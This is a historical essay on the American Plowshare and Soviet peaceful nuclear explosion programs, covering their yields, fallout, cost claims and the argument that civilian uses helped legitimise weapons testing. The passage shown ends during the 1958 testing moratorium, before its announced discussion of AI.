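# Peaceful Nuclear Explosions: How Civilian Uses Kept a Dangerous Program Alive, What Ended It, and What This Suggests for AI

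## What peaceful nuclear explosions were

A peaceful nuclear explosion is a nuclear explosion that a government sets off for a declared civilian purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas from rock. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the only large programs. The American program, Plowshare, carried out its explosions between 1961 and 1973. The Soviet program, called Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy, or Program No. 7, ran from 1965 to 1988. Together they set off about 150 explosions, or more than 180 counting all the tests done only to develop the devices. In both countries the explosives came from nuclear weapons laboratories, so the definition depends on the declared purpose, not the hardware.

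### Yield, fallout and depth

A nuclear explosive gets its energy from fission, which splits the nuclei of heavy elements (uranium or plutonium), and fusion, which joins the nuclei of light ones, chiefly forms of hydrogen. Engineers measure the energy released, called the yield, in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's official test list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) lists yields from 0.01 to 140 kilotons for Soviet peaceful explosives, with the great majority between 2 and 20. Nordyke had been a center director at Livermore, the California weapons laboratory that led Plowshare.

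The balance between the two reactions matters because fission produces most of the long-lived fallout, the radioactive material that settles out of the air after an explosion. Each nucleus that splits leaves fragments, most of them radioactive, and a few kinds, such as strontium-90 and cesium-137, remain so for decades. Fusion leaves no such fragments, but it produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and releases neutrons that make the casing and surrounding rock radioactive. A fusion explosive needs a small fission explosion to set it off, so designers could reduce the fission products but never eliminate them. Nordyke estimates that using fusion cut both radioactivity and cost by about a factor of ten for a given yield.

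Chagan, the first Soviet peaceful explosion, shows how far designers could reduce fission and why doing so did not eliminate radioactivity. The fission trigger supplied only about 5 to 7 of the explosion's 140 kilotons. Yet most of the radiation on the crater's lip several days later came from cobalt-60, which forms when neutrons strike ordinary cobalt, often present in small amounts in steel. Tritium was less of a concern in digging than in gas production, where it mixes into the gas and is impractical to filter out.

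The effect of an underground nuclear explosion depends mainly on its depth. The heat vaporizes the nearest rock, and the hot gas pushes out a cavity. In an excavation explosion, which is set off close to the surface, the gas lifts the ground above until it breaks apart and flies outward, leaving a crater and carrying out part of the radioactivity. A contained explosion is deep enough for the overlying rock to hold, and is meant to keep the radioactivity underground. As the cavity cools, its roof falls in for most kinds of rock, leaving a tall column of rubble called a chimney, though in salt the cavity can stay open. Sometimes gas or dust still escapes, which is called venting, as it did from Gnome, the first Plowshare explosion.

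A larger explosion needs a deeper hole, though not in proportion. To compare craters, Nordyke uses a scaled depth:

scaled depth = depth in meters ÷ (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4)

Ten times the yield therefore calls for only about twice the depth. Sedan, the largest Plowshare explosion, released 104 kilotons at 194 meters, a scaled depth of about 49. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000), an earlier edition of the official list, it threw out 12 million tons of Nevada desert and left a crater 390 meters across and 98 meters deep. Chagan was somewhat shallower for its yield, at a scaled depth of 42, and about a fifth of its radioactivity escaped into the air. Nine months later Soviet scientists fired a small charge at a scaled depth of 47, and 3.5 percent escaped. They attributed Chagan's larger release to its shallow burial; Nordyke thinks the waterlogged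 rock around it almost certainly contributed. Gasbuggy, a 1967 gas experiment in New Mexico, was far deeper. It released 29 kilotons at 1,292 meters, a scaled depth of about 480, and made a chimney some 100 meters high but no crater.

Digging a crater with a nuclear explosive always released some radioactivity, because the explosion had to break through the surface. A contained explosion avoided that release but left radioactivity in the rock where a company hoped to extract or store gas.

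### What people proposed to do with them

Proposals to move earth came first. In June 1950 Fred Reines, a young physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote a short article that discussed canals, mining, icebergs and melting the polar icecap. Nordyke quotes its conclusion that radioactivity would keep such uses "extremely limited in scope". Fusion explosives revived interest. *"Peaceful" Nuclear Explosives* (Pell, 2023) recounts that Harold Brown, a physicist at Livermore, began to consider blasting sea-level canals when the Suez crisis of 1956 disrupted world trade. By the end of 1958 the laboratory's director, Edward Teller, had a whole program in mind. A fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site, as the American test site is now known, lists two harbors and a canal in Alaska, a channel through a Pacific reef, oil from tar sands and shale, artificial aquifers, and mining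 by leaching.

The most ambitious plans on each side were for canals. American planners studied a sea-level replacement for the Panama Canal. Soviet planners wanted to divert water from the Pechora, which flows north to the Arctic, into the Volga basin and the shrinking Caspian Sea. They proposed using several hundred nuclear explosives to dig the central 65 kilometers of that canal, and they made a preliminary estimate that this would cut the cost by a factor of two to three.

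Contained explosions had more varied uses. In gas stimulation, the blast breaks up dense rock so that trapped natural gas can flow to a well. In salt, it creates a cavern for storing oil or gas. The burst of neutrons can turn a target of heavy atoms into heavier elements, or into isotopes (variant forms of an element) for research and medicine. The blast also sends strong seismic waves deep into the earth, which geologists can record at distant stations to work out what kinds of rock the waves passed through. Soviet engineers added another use in 1966, when they began closing runaway gas wells with nuclear explosions.

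The two countries favored different uses. Six of Plowshare's twelve field experiments made craters, compared with ten of the 122 Soviet explosions in Nordyke's tally. The most common Soviet uses were seismic sounding, with 39 explosions, and creating storage caverns, with 25.

### The two programs

President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953 set the mood in which Plowshare began. Eisenhower was talking about nuclear material for power, medicine and farming, but the speech made peaceful uses of the atom a declared national aim, and weapons designers had an obvious contribution to offer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* credits the speech with first raising the idea of nonmilitary explosions, though Reines's article had done so in 1950.

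The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up Plowshare in June 1957, inside its Division of Military Application, and took the name from Isaiah's line about beating swords into plowshares. Until 1975 the AEC built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear energy and judged the safety of both. Private gas companies later joined as partners and paid much of the cost of the gas experiments.

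The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the entire Soviet nuclear weapons program, also sponsored the country's peaceful explosions. Alexander Zakharenkov, a chief weapons designer at the Chelyabinsk-70 laboratory, headed the work, and about ten ministries took part, including those for geology, gas and oil. Efim Slavskiy, the minister of medium machine building, was enthusiastic about peaceful explosions. He ordered the Chagan explosion, which made a lake, and was reportedly the first person to swim in it. Nordyke presumes that the peaceful program started late because the Soviet Union had been campaigning for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have covered peaceful explosions too.

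The main dates, from Nordyke and the Department of Energy, are these:

- 1953: Eisenhower gives the Atoms for Peace speech.
- 1957: The AEC sets up Plowshare. In September it fires Rainier, a contained weapons test of 1.7 kilotons that gives Plowshare's planners their first real data on underground explosions.
- 1958: The AEC announces Plowshare in June. In the autumn a moratorium stops all American nuclear testing for almost three years.
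- 1961: Gnome, in a New Mexico salt bed, is the first Plowshare explosion.
- 1963: The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and underground ones whose debris crosses a border.
- 1965: Chagan opens the Soviet program.
- 1973: Rio Blanco, a gas experiment in Colorado, is the last Plowshare explosion.
- 1976: The two governments sign a treaty that limits each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons.
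- 1977: Plowshare ends.
- 1988: The Soviet Union sets off its last peaceful explosion. A moratorium on all its nuclear explosions follows in 1989.
- 1996: The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty opens for signature. Its ban, which takes effect only once the treaty enters into force, covers peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests.

The Department of Energy dates the end of Plowshare to 1975, while Nordyke and Livermore date it to 1977. No Plowshare explosion took place after 1973.

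Sources disagree more on totals than on dates, partly because one test can involve several devices. Buggy, in 1968, fired a row of five to cut a trench. The official American total is 27 tests, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, a catalogue entry, counts 35 detonations in those tests, and the department's 2015 test list counts 36. Two Russian ministries published a catalogue for the Soviet Union in 1996, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces its totals. Nordyke made his own count for each country.

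| Count | Explosions for civilian uses | Tests to develop devices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Department of Energy | not separated | not separated | 27 (35 or 36 devices) |
| United States, Nordyke | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Soviet Union, Nordyke | 122 (about 128 devices) | left out | 122 |
| Soviet Union, Russian ministries | 124 (135 devices) | 32 (38 devices) | 156 (173 devices) |

The usual comparison of 27 American explosions with 124 Soviet ones is inconsistent because only the American figure includes device tests. The Soviet Union carried out about ten times as many explosions as the United States without device tests for either country, and fewer than six times as many with them for both. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculates in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* that almost 22 percent of Soviet nuclear tests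 were related to peaceful explosions, compared with 2.5 percent of American ones.

Even the official American count depends on how the tests were classified. The Department of Energy acknowledges that several other tests, listed as "weapons related", also had to do with Plowshare explosives.

### The argument from civilian benefit

People defended nuclear explosives by pointing to their civilian uses well before either program existed. The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device on 29 August 1949. That November, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, spoke at the United Nations against an American-backed plan to put all atomic energy production under international ownership, with rigid inspection. He said his country was using atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. TIME's *The Magic Mountain* quotes him as telling the delegates, "We are razing mountains; we are irrigating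 deserts." Within days he explained that he meant large blasting works, as New Zealand's Grey River Argus reported in *Soviet's Atomic Explosions to Blow Up Rocks* (1949).

None of this was happening. The Russian ministries' catalogue lists one Soviet nuclear explosion in 1949, the August weapons test, and none in 1950. *Pravda* had quietly changed the speech to say that the Soviets wanted to raze mountains, not that they were already doing it. TIME's *Fission Wishin* reported the change the following month. The first real Soviet attempt to reshape the land this way, Chagan, came more than fifteen years later.

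Although the speech was false, it is the first clear instance of what one can call the benign-use justification, the argument that a country should develop a dangerous capability because of the good its civilian uses will do. Vyshinsky also used the promised good as a reason to refuse a particular form of control. According to the record of the United Nations' *Two Hundred and Fifty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1949), he told the General Assembly on 23 November that the American plan was meant to prevent the development of atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and demanded that nobody hold the Soviet Union back from developing it.

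The American delegate, John Hickerson, would not say whether the story about the mountains was nonsense. He answered that a nation with devices able to level mountains also has devices able to level cities. Nuclear explosives are what was later called dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and harmful or military ends. What designers learn from them is dual-use too. *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a Livermore report from the 1980s, concedes that any peaceful use of nuclear explosives could further weapons research. Less than eight years after Hickerson's reply, the US government set up Plowshare and began arguing for civilian uses itself.

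Plowshare then ran for about twenty years without putting any explosion to regular industrial use, and the Soviet program outlived it by more than a decade. There are three main views of why the programs lasted. One is that the benefits were real, or close enough to justify the work, but were lost because of public fear. Another is that the case for civilian uses helped the weapons program by giving its laboratories more to test and a better public image. The third is that the promoters sincerely believed in the work and their governments let them judge its value.

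## The view that the benefits were real and fear wasted them

Several of the scientists who built Plowshare blamed its end on public fear. Edward Teller still held this view in 1996, when he said in the interview *An effort to use nuclear weapons in a peaceful way (Part 2)* that work on peaceful explosions had stopped prematurely because people feared nuclear explosives. He expected somebody to take it up again. Milo Nordyke gave a more cautious version of this view in the 1990s. Harold Brown and Gerald Johnson, who began the first systematic study of peaceful explosions at Livermore in 1957, had supplied much of the engineering case for them.

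That case rested on two claims, that nuclear explosives would do very large jobs for a fraction of the usual price and that designers could reduce the radioactivity until it hardly mattered. If both were correct, the public gave up a great deal of cheap work to avoid a negligible risk.

### Why large explosions looked cheap

The expensive part of a fusion explosive is its fission trigger, which needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The same trigger can set off a small fusion charge or a large one, and additional fusion fuel costs little, so the price rises far more slowly than the yield. William Berman and Lee Hydeman, two lawyers who had worked at the AEC, explained this in a 1961 article, *Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, which shares its title with the later Livermore report.

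The AEC's published charges followed this pattern. Johnson (1960), in *Industrial and Scientific Applications of Nuclear Explosions*, listed them as $500,000 in the kiloton range, $750,000 for tens of kilotons and $1 million in the megaton range. The charge for one megaton was therefore only twice the charge for one kiloton, for 1,000 times the energy.

The AEC later projected even lower charges, which Bernard Spinrad gave in *Possibilities for Peaceful Nuclear Explosives* (1969) as $350,000 for 10 kilotons and $600,000 for 2 megatons. Spinrad, who directed the nuclear power division of the International Atomic Energy Agency, calculated that the same energy from TNT would cost $4 million for the smaller yield and $800 million for the larger. A 25-kiloton nuclear explosive also fits down a hole less than a meter wide, while 25,000 tons of TNT would fill a sphere 30 meters across.

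Excavation offered a further saving. A contractor who uses chemical explosives breaks the rock and then pays for machines to haul it away, which is the expensive part. David Lombard pointed out in *Plowshare* (1961) that a nuclear explosion breaks the rock and throws it out of the hole in one operation. An explosion with ten times the yield moves only seven or eight times as much earth, partly because it has to lift the earth higher, but it costs much less than seven times as much.

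In *Excavation with Nuclear Explosives* (1963), Johnson reprinted his 1960 cost estimates for craters in dry desert soil. His totals include the price of the explosive, drilling and field operations. By 1963 he knew that the predicted crater volumes were about twice what they should have been, so the last column gives the cost recalculated with half the volume.

| Yield | Explosive | Total cost | Predicted crater (cubic yards) | Cost per cubic yard | Cost with half the volume |
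|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | $500,000 | $1.1 million | 210,000 | $5.25 | $10.50 |
| 10 kilotons | $500,000 | $1.4 million | 1.6 million | $0.88 | $1.75 |
| 100 kilotons | $750,000 | $2.05 million | 12 million | $0.17 | $0.34 |
| 1 megaton | $1 million | $3.6 million | 96 million | $0.04 | $0.08 |

Teller (1963), in *Plowshare*, put the cost of conventional digging at about $1 per cubic yard and concluded that nuclear explosions were already cheaper at 50 kilotons or more. Johnson's corrected figures are consistent with that conclusion, since they fall below $1 per cubic yard somewhere between 10 and 100 kilotons.

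### What Sedan's earth cost to move

Sedan, the 104-kiloton explosion of July 1962, allows a check against a real hole. Its yield fell between two of the AEC's price bands, so its explosive would have cost somewhere from $750,000 to $1 million. With the official figure of 12 million tons of earth, the arithmetic is:

$750,000 ÷ 12 million tons = about 6 cents a ton

$1,000,000 ÷ 12 million tons = about 8 cents a ton

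The tonnage is probably too high. Johnson reported a measured crater volume of 6.7 million cubic yards, and desert sand and gravel usually weighs about 1.3 to 1.5 tons per cubic yard. That makes 9 or 10 million tons, at a cost of roughly 8 to 11 cents a ton, so the explosive was very cheap at either tonnage.

The AEC's charge, however, covered only supplying and firing the explosive. Johnson expected the whole Gnome experiment to cost about $4 million, several times the charge for its explosive, although Gnome carried more scientific instruments than usual. For a plain excavation of about 100 kilotons, he listed a total cost of $2.05 million, or 31 cents per cubic yard of the crater that Sedan actually made.

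Berman and Hydeman report that Johnson gave Congress a higher estimate in 1960. He allowed $1 million for the explosive and $2 million for site preparation, safety studies and precautions after the shot. He expected the explosion to move 13 million cubic yards at about a tenth of the conventional cost, which he took to be $2 per cubic yard. Dividing the same $3 million by Sedan's measured volume gives 45 cents per cubic yard, which is between a fifth and a quarter of Johnson's conventional price and nearly half of Teller's.

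Neither estimate lists evacuation, long-term monitoring or compensation for damage. Teller thought that digging a harbor would require evacuating people within 3 to 15 miles, depending on the size of the explosion. Pell recounts that fallout predictions for a canal across Central America suggested up to 30,000 people might have to leave. Environmental studies could also cost more than the explosive. Johnson put the cost of the survey for one proposed harbor in Alaska at several million dollars and recommended equally thorough surveys for future projects.

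The engineers had also overestimated how much earth the explosions would move. In 1958 Brown and Johnson estimated that 100 kilotons could remove 25 million cubic yards. The estimate fell to 12 million in 1960 and to 9.7 million just before Sedan, which then moved 6.7 million. In 1969 Spinrad nevertheless described the crater as somewhat larger than expected. Johnson argued that if a crater came out half the planned size, engineers could double the yield at little extra cost. He was right about the price of the explosive, but a larger yield also brings a stronger ground shock and a wider area to evacuate.

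Even with these corrections, nuclear explosives kept a cost advantage for very large excavations. At Sedan's scale they were perhaps two to six times cheaper, excluding the costs of evacuation and damage, while the early estimates had implied ten times or more.

### Teller's campaign

Brown and Johnson took the idea to general readers in December 1958, in Scientific American's *Non-Military Uses of Nuclear Explosives*. In a passage that Pell quotes, they asked, "What peaceful end could ever be served by a nuclear explosion?" Their answers included harbors, mining, power and underground reservoirs in dry country.

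Teller was the program's best-known advocate. He recalled that the name Plowshare began as a Los Alamos joke at Livermore's expense, which Livermore adopted because people there liked it. According to Nautilus' *Edward Teller Tried to Move Mountains with Nuclear Bombs*, he was in Alaska in June 1959 to promote a harbor that planners first meant to blast with four 100-kiloton bombs and two one-megaton bombs. An Anchorage newspaper printed his offer to Alaskans: "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us a card." Three years later, he promised in a book with Allen Brown that "we will change the earth's surface to suit us."

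His 1963 paper estimated the cost of some of these projects. A sizable harbor would cost $1 million to $10 million, which he compared to what people used to pay merely to equip one. A canal through the Aleutian Islands would cost $20 million, and one across the Malay Peninsula would cost nearly $1 billion and shorten the voyage between Japan and India by almost a thousand miles. He also proposed a harbor near Alaskan coal deposits, so that Japan, the first country to suffer from a nuclear bomb, might be the first to benefit from a peaceful explosion.

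Nuclear excavation was attractive partly because of its speed. Berman and Hydeman reported an estimate that nuclear explosives could open a sea-level canal across Central America in four years, compared with ten to twelve by conventional methods. In June 1960 a U.S. House committee concluded that such a canal would probably not be economically feasible in the foreseeable future without nuclear explosives. Johnson expected them to make excavating the canal up to several times cheaper, and simpler jobs, such as diverting a river, as much as a hundred times cheaper.

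Economists gave the program some support too. In 1965 the AEC published *General Report on the Economics of the Peaceful Uses of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, which it had commissioned from Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, and Klaus-Peter Heiss. They found substantial potential benefits in digging, mining, shale oil and natural gas. But John Kelly, who ran the AEC's division for peaceful explosives, warned in the preface that there was not yet enough data for a definitive economic analysis.

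### The technical answer to fallout

Lombard set out how Livermore hoped to control radioactivity in excavation. Engineers would bury the explosive deeply enough to keep more than 95 percent of the radioactivity underground. Most of what escaped would cling to fairly large particles and fall nearby in a pattern forecasters could predict. Designers would also get more of the energy from fusion, and they could wrap the device in a material such as boron to absorb neutrons before they made the surrounding rock radioactive.

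Teller hoped to go much further. In 1960 he told Congress, "not with certainty, but with quite a bit of hope," that worry about radioactivity might disappear completely. By 1963 he had no doubt that people would be able to walk into a fresh crater and receive no more radiation than Livermore routinely allowed its own staff. He acknowledged that nobody had yet made such an explosive, but thought it would take only a few more years.

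Livermore did make its explosives much cleaner. Nordyke reports that nine tests between 1963 and 1970 led to an excavation explosive with very little fission. Digging a crater with it would release fewer fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion produces. Spinrad applied that figure to a 25-kiloton device, where 20 tons is less than a thousandth of the yield. An all-fission explosive of that size would release more than sixty times as much if 5 percent of its fission products escaped. Sedan's device was much less clean, with fission supplying just under 30 percent of its yield.

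The 20-ton figure is limited evidence. It leaves out tritium and the radioactivity that neutrons create in rock and metal. It also applies to a single explosive, while a long canal would need hundreds, and three hundred could release the fission products of 6 kilotons. The finished design was never used to dig a crater, since the United States made its last one in December 1968 and development of the explosive continued until 1970.

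Gas stimulation required a different compromise. In a contained explosion, most of the fission products end up in melted rock, which hardens into glass at the bottom of the cavity. Tritium from the fusion reaction was the greater problem, so the reliance on fusion that made excavation explosives cleaner was a drawback in a gas well. Livermore developed a device for gas wells that produced less than 0.2 grams of tritium, most of it from neutrons striking the surrounding rock. The device was less than 20 centimeters across, which reduced the cost of the hole. The Rio Blanco experiment used three of these devices in one well.

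According to Nordyke, projections for commercial use of the gas put public exposure below one percent of the natural background radiation that everybody receives from rocks, food and outer space. The environmental statement for Rio Blanco made a similar forecast for people living near the well while its operators burned off gas during testing. Background radiation varies by far more than one percent between towns, and few people consider this when they decide where to live.

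### Whether the fear was unreasonable

This comparison is the strongest part of the case. If people accept the natural variation in radiation, it is hard to see why a hundredth of the background dose should rule out a useful source of gas. Berman and Hydeman made a related point that the public seemed to accept the yearly death toll from cars calmly. Teller complained of "exaggerated and unwarranted fears" and of news media that had wrongly blamed nuclear tests for a hard winter. According to Nordyke, by the early 1970s it had become difficult if not impossible to win acceptance in the United States for any product containing even a little radioactivity.

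Some of the reassurance was careless, though. Morgenstern and Heiss compared the fear of nuclear explosions to the early belief that train passengers could not survive speeds of 15 to 20 miles per hour. They wrote that hundreds of nuclear explosions, above and below ground, had caused no known accident. This was wrong, and Johnson had described a counterexample two years earlier. In March 1954 an American bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread heavy fallout over inhabited islands about 100 miles away, and the authorities had to evacuate them. The two economists also mentioned that people had welcomed the automobile without foreseeing what its exhaust would do to their health, which counts against their own argument.

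Johnson took public distrust more seriously than Teller did. He called public confidence the program's greatest problem, but he did not think better publicity alone would solve it. The exact quantities and kinds of radioactivity from the new explosives were still secret because they could reveal how nuclear weapons worked. He saw little chance of great progress unless the government found a way to let outsiders examine and debate the evidence. People who refused to rely on figures they could not check were not necessarily irrational, even if the figures were right.

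### What would have to be true

The view that fear wasted real benefits holds only if the explosions would still have saved money after counting every cost, including the evacuations and damage claims that the early estimates left out. The devices also had to work in the ground as predicted. As late as 1969, Spinrad wrote that nobody knew exactly what fraction of the radioactivity a given explosion would release, particularly near the surface. He expected only a few straightforward projects to be complete by 1980.

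The projects also needed customers in suitable places. Teller recognized that people need harbors near where they live but do not want explosions there. He hoped that in some cases a new harbor would attract people to an uninhabited area. But he also noted that the Hawaiians, whose islands he thought well suited to the idea, were reluctant to go first.

The cost-scaling argument was weaker for gas. One enormous explosion can dig an enormous hole, but gas is spread over wide areas and each well drains only its own surroundings. Nordyke concluded that nuclear gas stimulation would pay only if companies used it in hundreds of wells over several decades. He thought that some uses, such as seismic sounding and oil stimulation, had probably been worth their cost at minimal risk to the public. Yet in the summary of his research, he regarded scale as the fundamental problem with the whole technology,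 because peaceful explosions could matter economically only if they were used at a great many sites, and every site was a possible source of radioactivity for the people nearby.

Finally, the view is right only if fear stopped the projects. Teller blamed fear, but in the same interview he gave a different reason for the failure of the sea-level canal in Panama. He said the ground there could not hold steep walls, so engineers would have had to move too much earth.

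## The view that the civilian case served the weapons program

Teller also had a military reason to want nuclear explosions. In the late 1950s, as more people called on governments to stop testing weapons, he was one of the best-known defenders of the tests. Critics of Plowshare suspected that arguing for civilian explosions was really a way to defend weapons testing, and that the promise of cheap canals survived because it was useful to the people who built bombs.

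That suspicion can mean several things. Plowshare could have been a cover, with the AEC labeling weapons tests as peaceful to get away with them, as other governments suspected India of doing in 1974. It could have provided legitimation, by making nuclear explosions look useful, so that a test ban would seem to give up something valuable. Or the two programs may have shared technology, so that designers working on one learned things they could use in the other. Legitimation, unlike a cover, does not require deceit, because someone can sincerely expect nuclear explosives to dig canals and also notice that this helps the case for weapons tests.

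### Morse's search for better arguments

The strongest document for this view is *Reasons for Further Nuclear Testing* (Morse, 1958), dated 20 January 1958, seven months after the AEC set up Plowshare. Captain John Morse, who advised the AEC's chairman on national security policy, wrote it after discussing nuclear tests with F. M. Dearborn, a special assistant to President Eisenhower, who asked for the reasoning in writing. Morse began from the premise that the government was losing the argument over testing. An annex listed the justifications that had failed and the replies they provoked, which Morse said were not his own views.

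| Argument for testing | Usual reply, according to Morse |
|---|---|
| Tests preserve American superiority | Both sides can already destroy the world, and if both stopped testing the United States would stay ahead |
| Past tests brought great progress | Progress toward what, if not more destruction? |
| Tests will produce defensive weapons | Any weapon is defensive if a country uses it that way |
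| Tests will produce weapons that damage only military targets | The military never talks about restraint, so this is a trick to justify more tests |
| Tests keep the laboratories and their scientists | Many people do not believe this, and many who do believe it do not care |
| Tests do little harm and help to avoid war | Admired figures such as Albert Schweitzer call them dangerous, and the AEC has a vested interest |

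Morse then proposed better reasons. Most concerned smaller weapons and "clean" ones, which would produce much less radioactivity. The civilian argument came last among the reasons based on self-interest. If designers could make nuclear explosives small and clean enough, Morse wrote, "nuclear dynamite will become commonplace", and perhaps in time cheaper than ordinary explosives. Stopping the tests would prevent this. Morse admitted that people laughed at the idea but expected them to change their minds.

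The memo is good evidence of legitimation. Morse, an AEC official, listed arguments that had not worked and offered replacements, including the promise of civilian uses. He reported that doubters were "invariably convinced" by the new approach. But he also called the new reasons the "true justifications" for testing, and nothing in the memo suggests that he thought them false. He did not mention Plowshare or propose disguising a weapons test as something else. Nuclear dynamite takes up one paragraph of the memo, which is about fifteen pages long including the annexes.

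The argument reached the President within a month. On 14 February, Dearborn's *Memorandum to the President* (1958) urged Eisenhower to make the world understand "the positive value of continued U.S. nuclear testing". Dearborn hoped to regain the initiative from the Soviet Union, as Atoms for Peace had done, and praised an article by Teller in that week's Life magazine. He attached a revised version of Morse's case, in which developing peaceful applications had become a numbered reason to continue testing. Morse now wrote that the United States could demonstrate some of these applications at once, but that a halt to testing would block most of them.

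### Clean bombs

The clean bomb was the main subject of both memos, and the campaign for it was already well under way. A clean bomb, like a clean excavation explosive, gets most of its energy from fusion. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, announced progress toward such weapons in July 1956 and drew much ridicule. In June 1957, the month the AEC set up Plowshare, Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the founder of the Livermore laboratory, made the case for clean bombs to Congress and then to Eisenhower, who was soon speaking of an "absolutely clean bomb". Senator Henry Jackson, who had visited Livermore, said a little more carefully that the scientists hoped to make the weapons "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite", according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the published source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

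The armed forces were less enthusiastic. Morse reported that military men almost universally saw little need for clean weapons, which weighed more than ordinary ones and used more expensive nuclear material. The version that Dearborn sent to Eisenhower acknowledged that the stockpile contained no clean weapons. Morse thought the officers were missing the political point, which was that the United States could not use nuclear weapons in a small war if people believed that any use would lead to total war. He argued that the weapons would be more useful the closer they came to conventional ones "in characteristics and reputation".

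The word "reputation" connects the clean bomb to nuclear dynamite. If contractors used a nuclear explosive to dig harbors, it would seem more like an ordinary tool, and so might a weapon based on it. Morse did not spell out this connection, but both ideas appear in the same short list. He also acknowledged that the armed forces would give up little. He wrote that a clean weapon could be made dirty with little more than an adjustment, so the country could promise to use clean weapons and still be able to use dirty ones.

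Clean weapons and clean excavation explosives also posed much the same design problem. The drawbacks that put officers off clean weapons, such as weight, mattered less in digging, because an explosive that a crane lowers into a shaft can be heavier than one that has to fit on a missile. A low release of radioactivity was also essential if people were to live near the crater. Excavation therefore gave Livermore a use for designs that its military customers did not much want. This fits the idea of shared technology, but it suggests that weapons researchers were looking for civilian work as well as benefiting from it.

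### Planning for underground tests

In the spring of 1958, the AEC was discussing Plowshare and the future of weapons testing together. *LASL Monthly Program Reports*, a later researcher's notes on AEC minutes and laboratory files, describes a meeting on 9 April about nonmilitary uses of nuclear explosives. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, said that a disarmament agreement might restrict all weapons tests to underground sites. He wanted the AEC to speed up its underground testing to gain more experience in case that happened. At the same meeting, the commissioners agreed to broaden Plowshare and raise its budget for the next fiscal year to $4 million.

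Six days later Teller, who had just become Livermore's director, wrote to the AEC with plans for both programs. For 1959 he proposed four to six underground weapons tests of 10 to 40 kilotons, an earth-moving explosion in Alaska, and two experiments in mining, power and isotope production. On 9 May Libby talked to General Alfred Starbird about possible sites in Chile and Utah for underground weapons tests, and about whether oil companies might be interested in nuclear explosions. Starbird ran the Division of Military Application, which was responsible for weapons tests and Plowshare, and he presented the budgets for both.

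The overlap was probably not a coincidence, since officials who expected to lose the right to test in the open air could learn something from almost any underground explosion. But the notes show that the same people planned both programs without disguising one as the other. They discussed weapons tests openly as weapons tests. Starbird did worry about how the weapons program itself would look, and he told the commissioners that the AEC should not appear to be rushing its underground tests in anticipation of a disarmament agreement.

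The people who built weapons also disagreed about how much testing they needed. In January 1958 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Starbird that his laboratory had become a little too bogged down in the mass production of weapon designs, and that a moratorium would at least force it to stop and think. He wrote that the prospect, "cast in the proper context, is not too painful". Livermore ran Plowshare, so an explanation based on the weapons program's interests has to rely on the interests of Livermore and its allies at the AEC.

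### Emelyanov's charge and Strauss's supposed remark

The accusation that Plowshare was a cover became public almost as soon as the program did. In September 1958, Gerald Johnson presented Plowshare at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The chief Soviet delegate, Vasiliy Emelyanov, then held an angry press conference. According to Nordyke, Emelyanov called the proposed explosions a "cover" for evading a halt to bomb tests and said they served "only political ends".

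Emelyanov had an obvious interest in saying so, because his government was campaigning for a complete test ban and an exception for peaceful explosions would have weakened it. He also had to disown Soviet scientists and engineers who had shown interest in such explosions. One of them, G. I. Pokrovskiy, had written in 1956 that it was time to begin experimenting with nuclear explosives in mining and construction. Seven years after Emelyanov's press conference, the Soviet Union began a much larger program of its own.

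He was still partly right. The memos by Morse and Dearborn, which he could not have seen, show that American officials valued peaceful explosions for their political effect, but they do not support the charge that the explosions were a cover for weapons tests. When the AEC finally fired Gnome in December 1961, the United States invited observers from every country in the United Nations, though the Soviet Union refused to send anybody. Inviting observers would have made a weapons test harder to hide, but it suited an effort to change opinion. According to Pell, Plowshare's primary objective was to demonstrate that nuclear explosives could serve peaceful purposes, and Gnome was meant to help with that as well as to produce data.

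Some of the data had a second use. Gnome's planners wanted to know how large a cavity salt could support without collapsing, because such cavities might be useful to industry. At the time, negotiators in Geneva were arguing about whether a country could muffle the seismic waves from a secret weapons test by firing it inside a large cavity. Gnome was relevant to both questions, whatever its sponsors intended.

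Strauss is often quoted as stating the political motive outright, saying that Plowshare would help to make world opinion "more favorable to weapons development and tests". Writers who repeat the line tend to cite *Atoms for Peace and War*, Hewlett and Holl's official history of the AEC in the Eisenhower years. But the occasion is unclear, and the line has been loosely linked both to a report to Congress in January 1958 and to statements the following month. Until somebody ties the words to a particular document, they are weaker evidence than Dearborn's memorandum, which has a date, an author and a similar purpose. Even if Strauss did say them, they show a wish to make nuclear explosives more acceptable, which is compatible with wanting to build a real canal.

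### Teller during the testing pause

The moratorium that began in the autumn of 1958 also applied to Plowshare. Until the moratorium ended, the program consisted of planning studies and experiments with chemical explosives, according to the Nevada National Security Site's fact sheet.

The pause hurt Livermore's weapons work too. Teller told the AEC that progress in weapons development would slow "very markedly" if the pause continued. The laboratory had cut its testing staff from 350 to about 150, and those who remained were mostly preparing for tests that might resume underground or in deep space.

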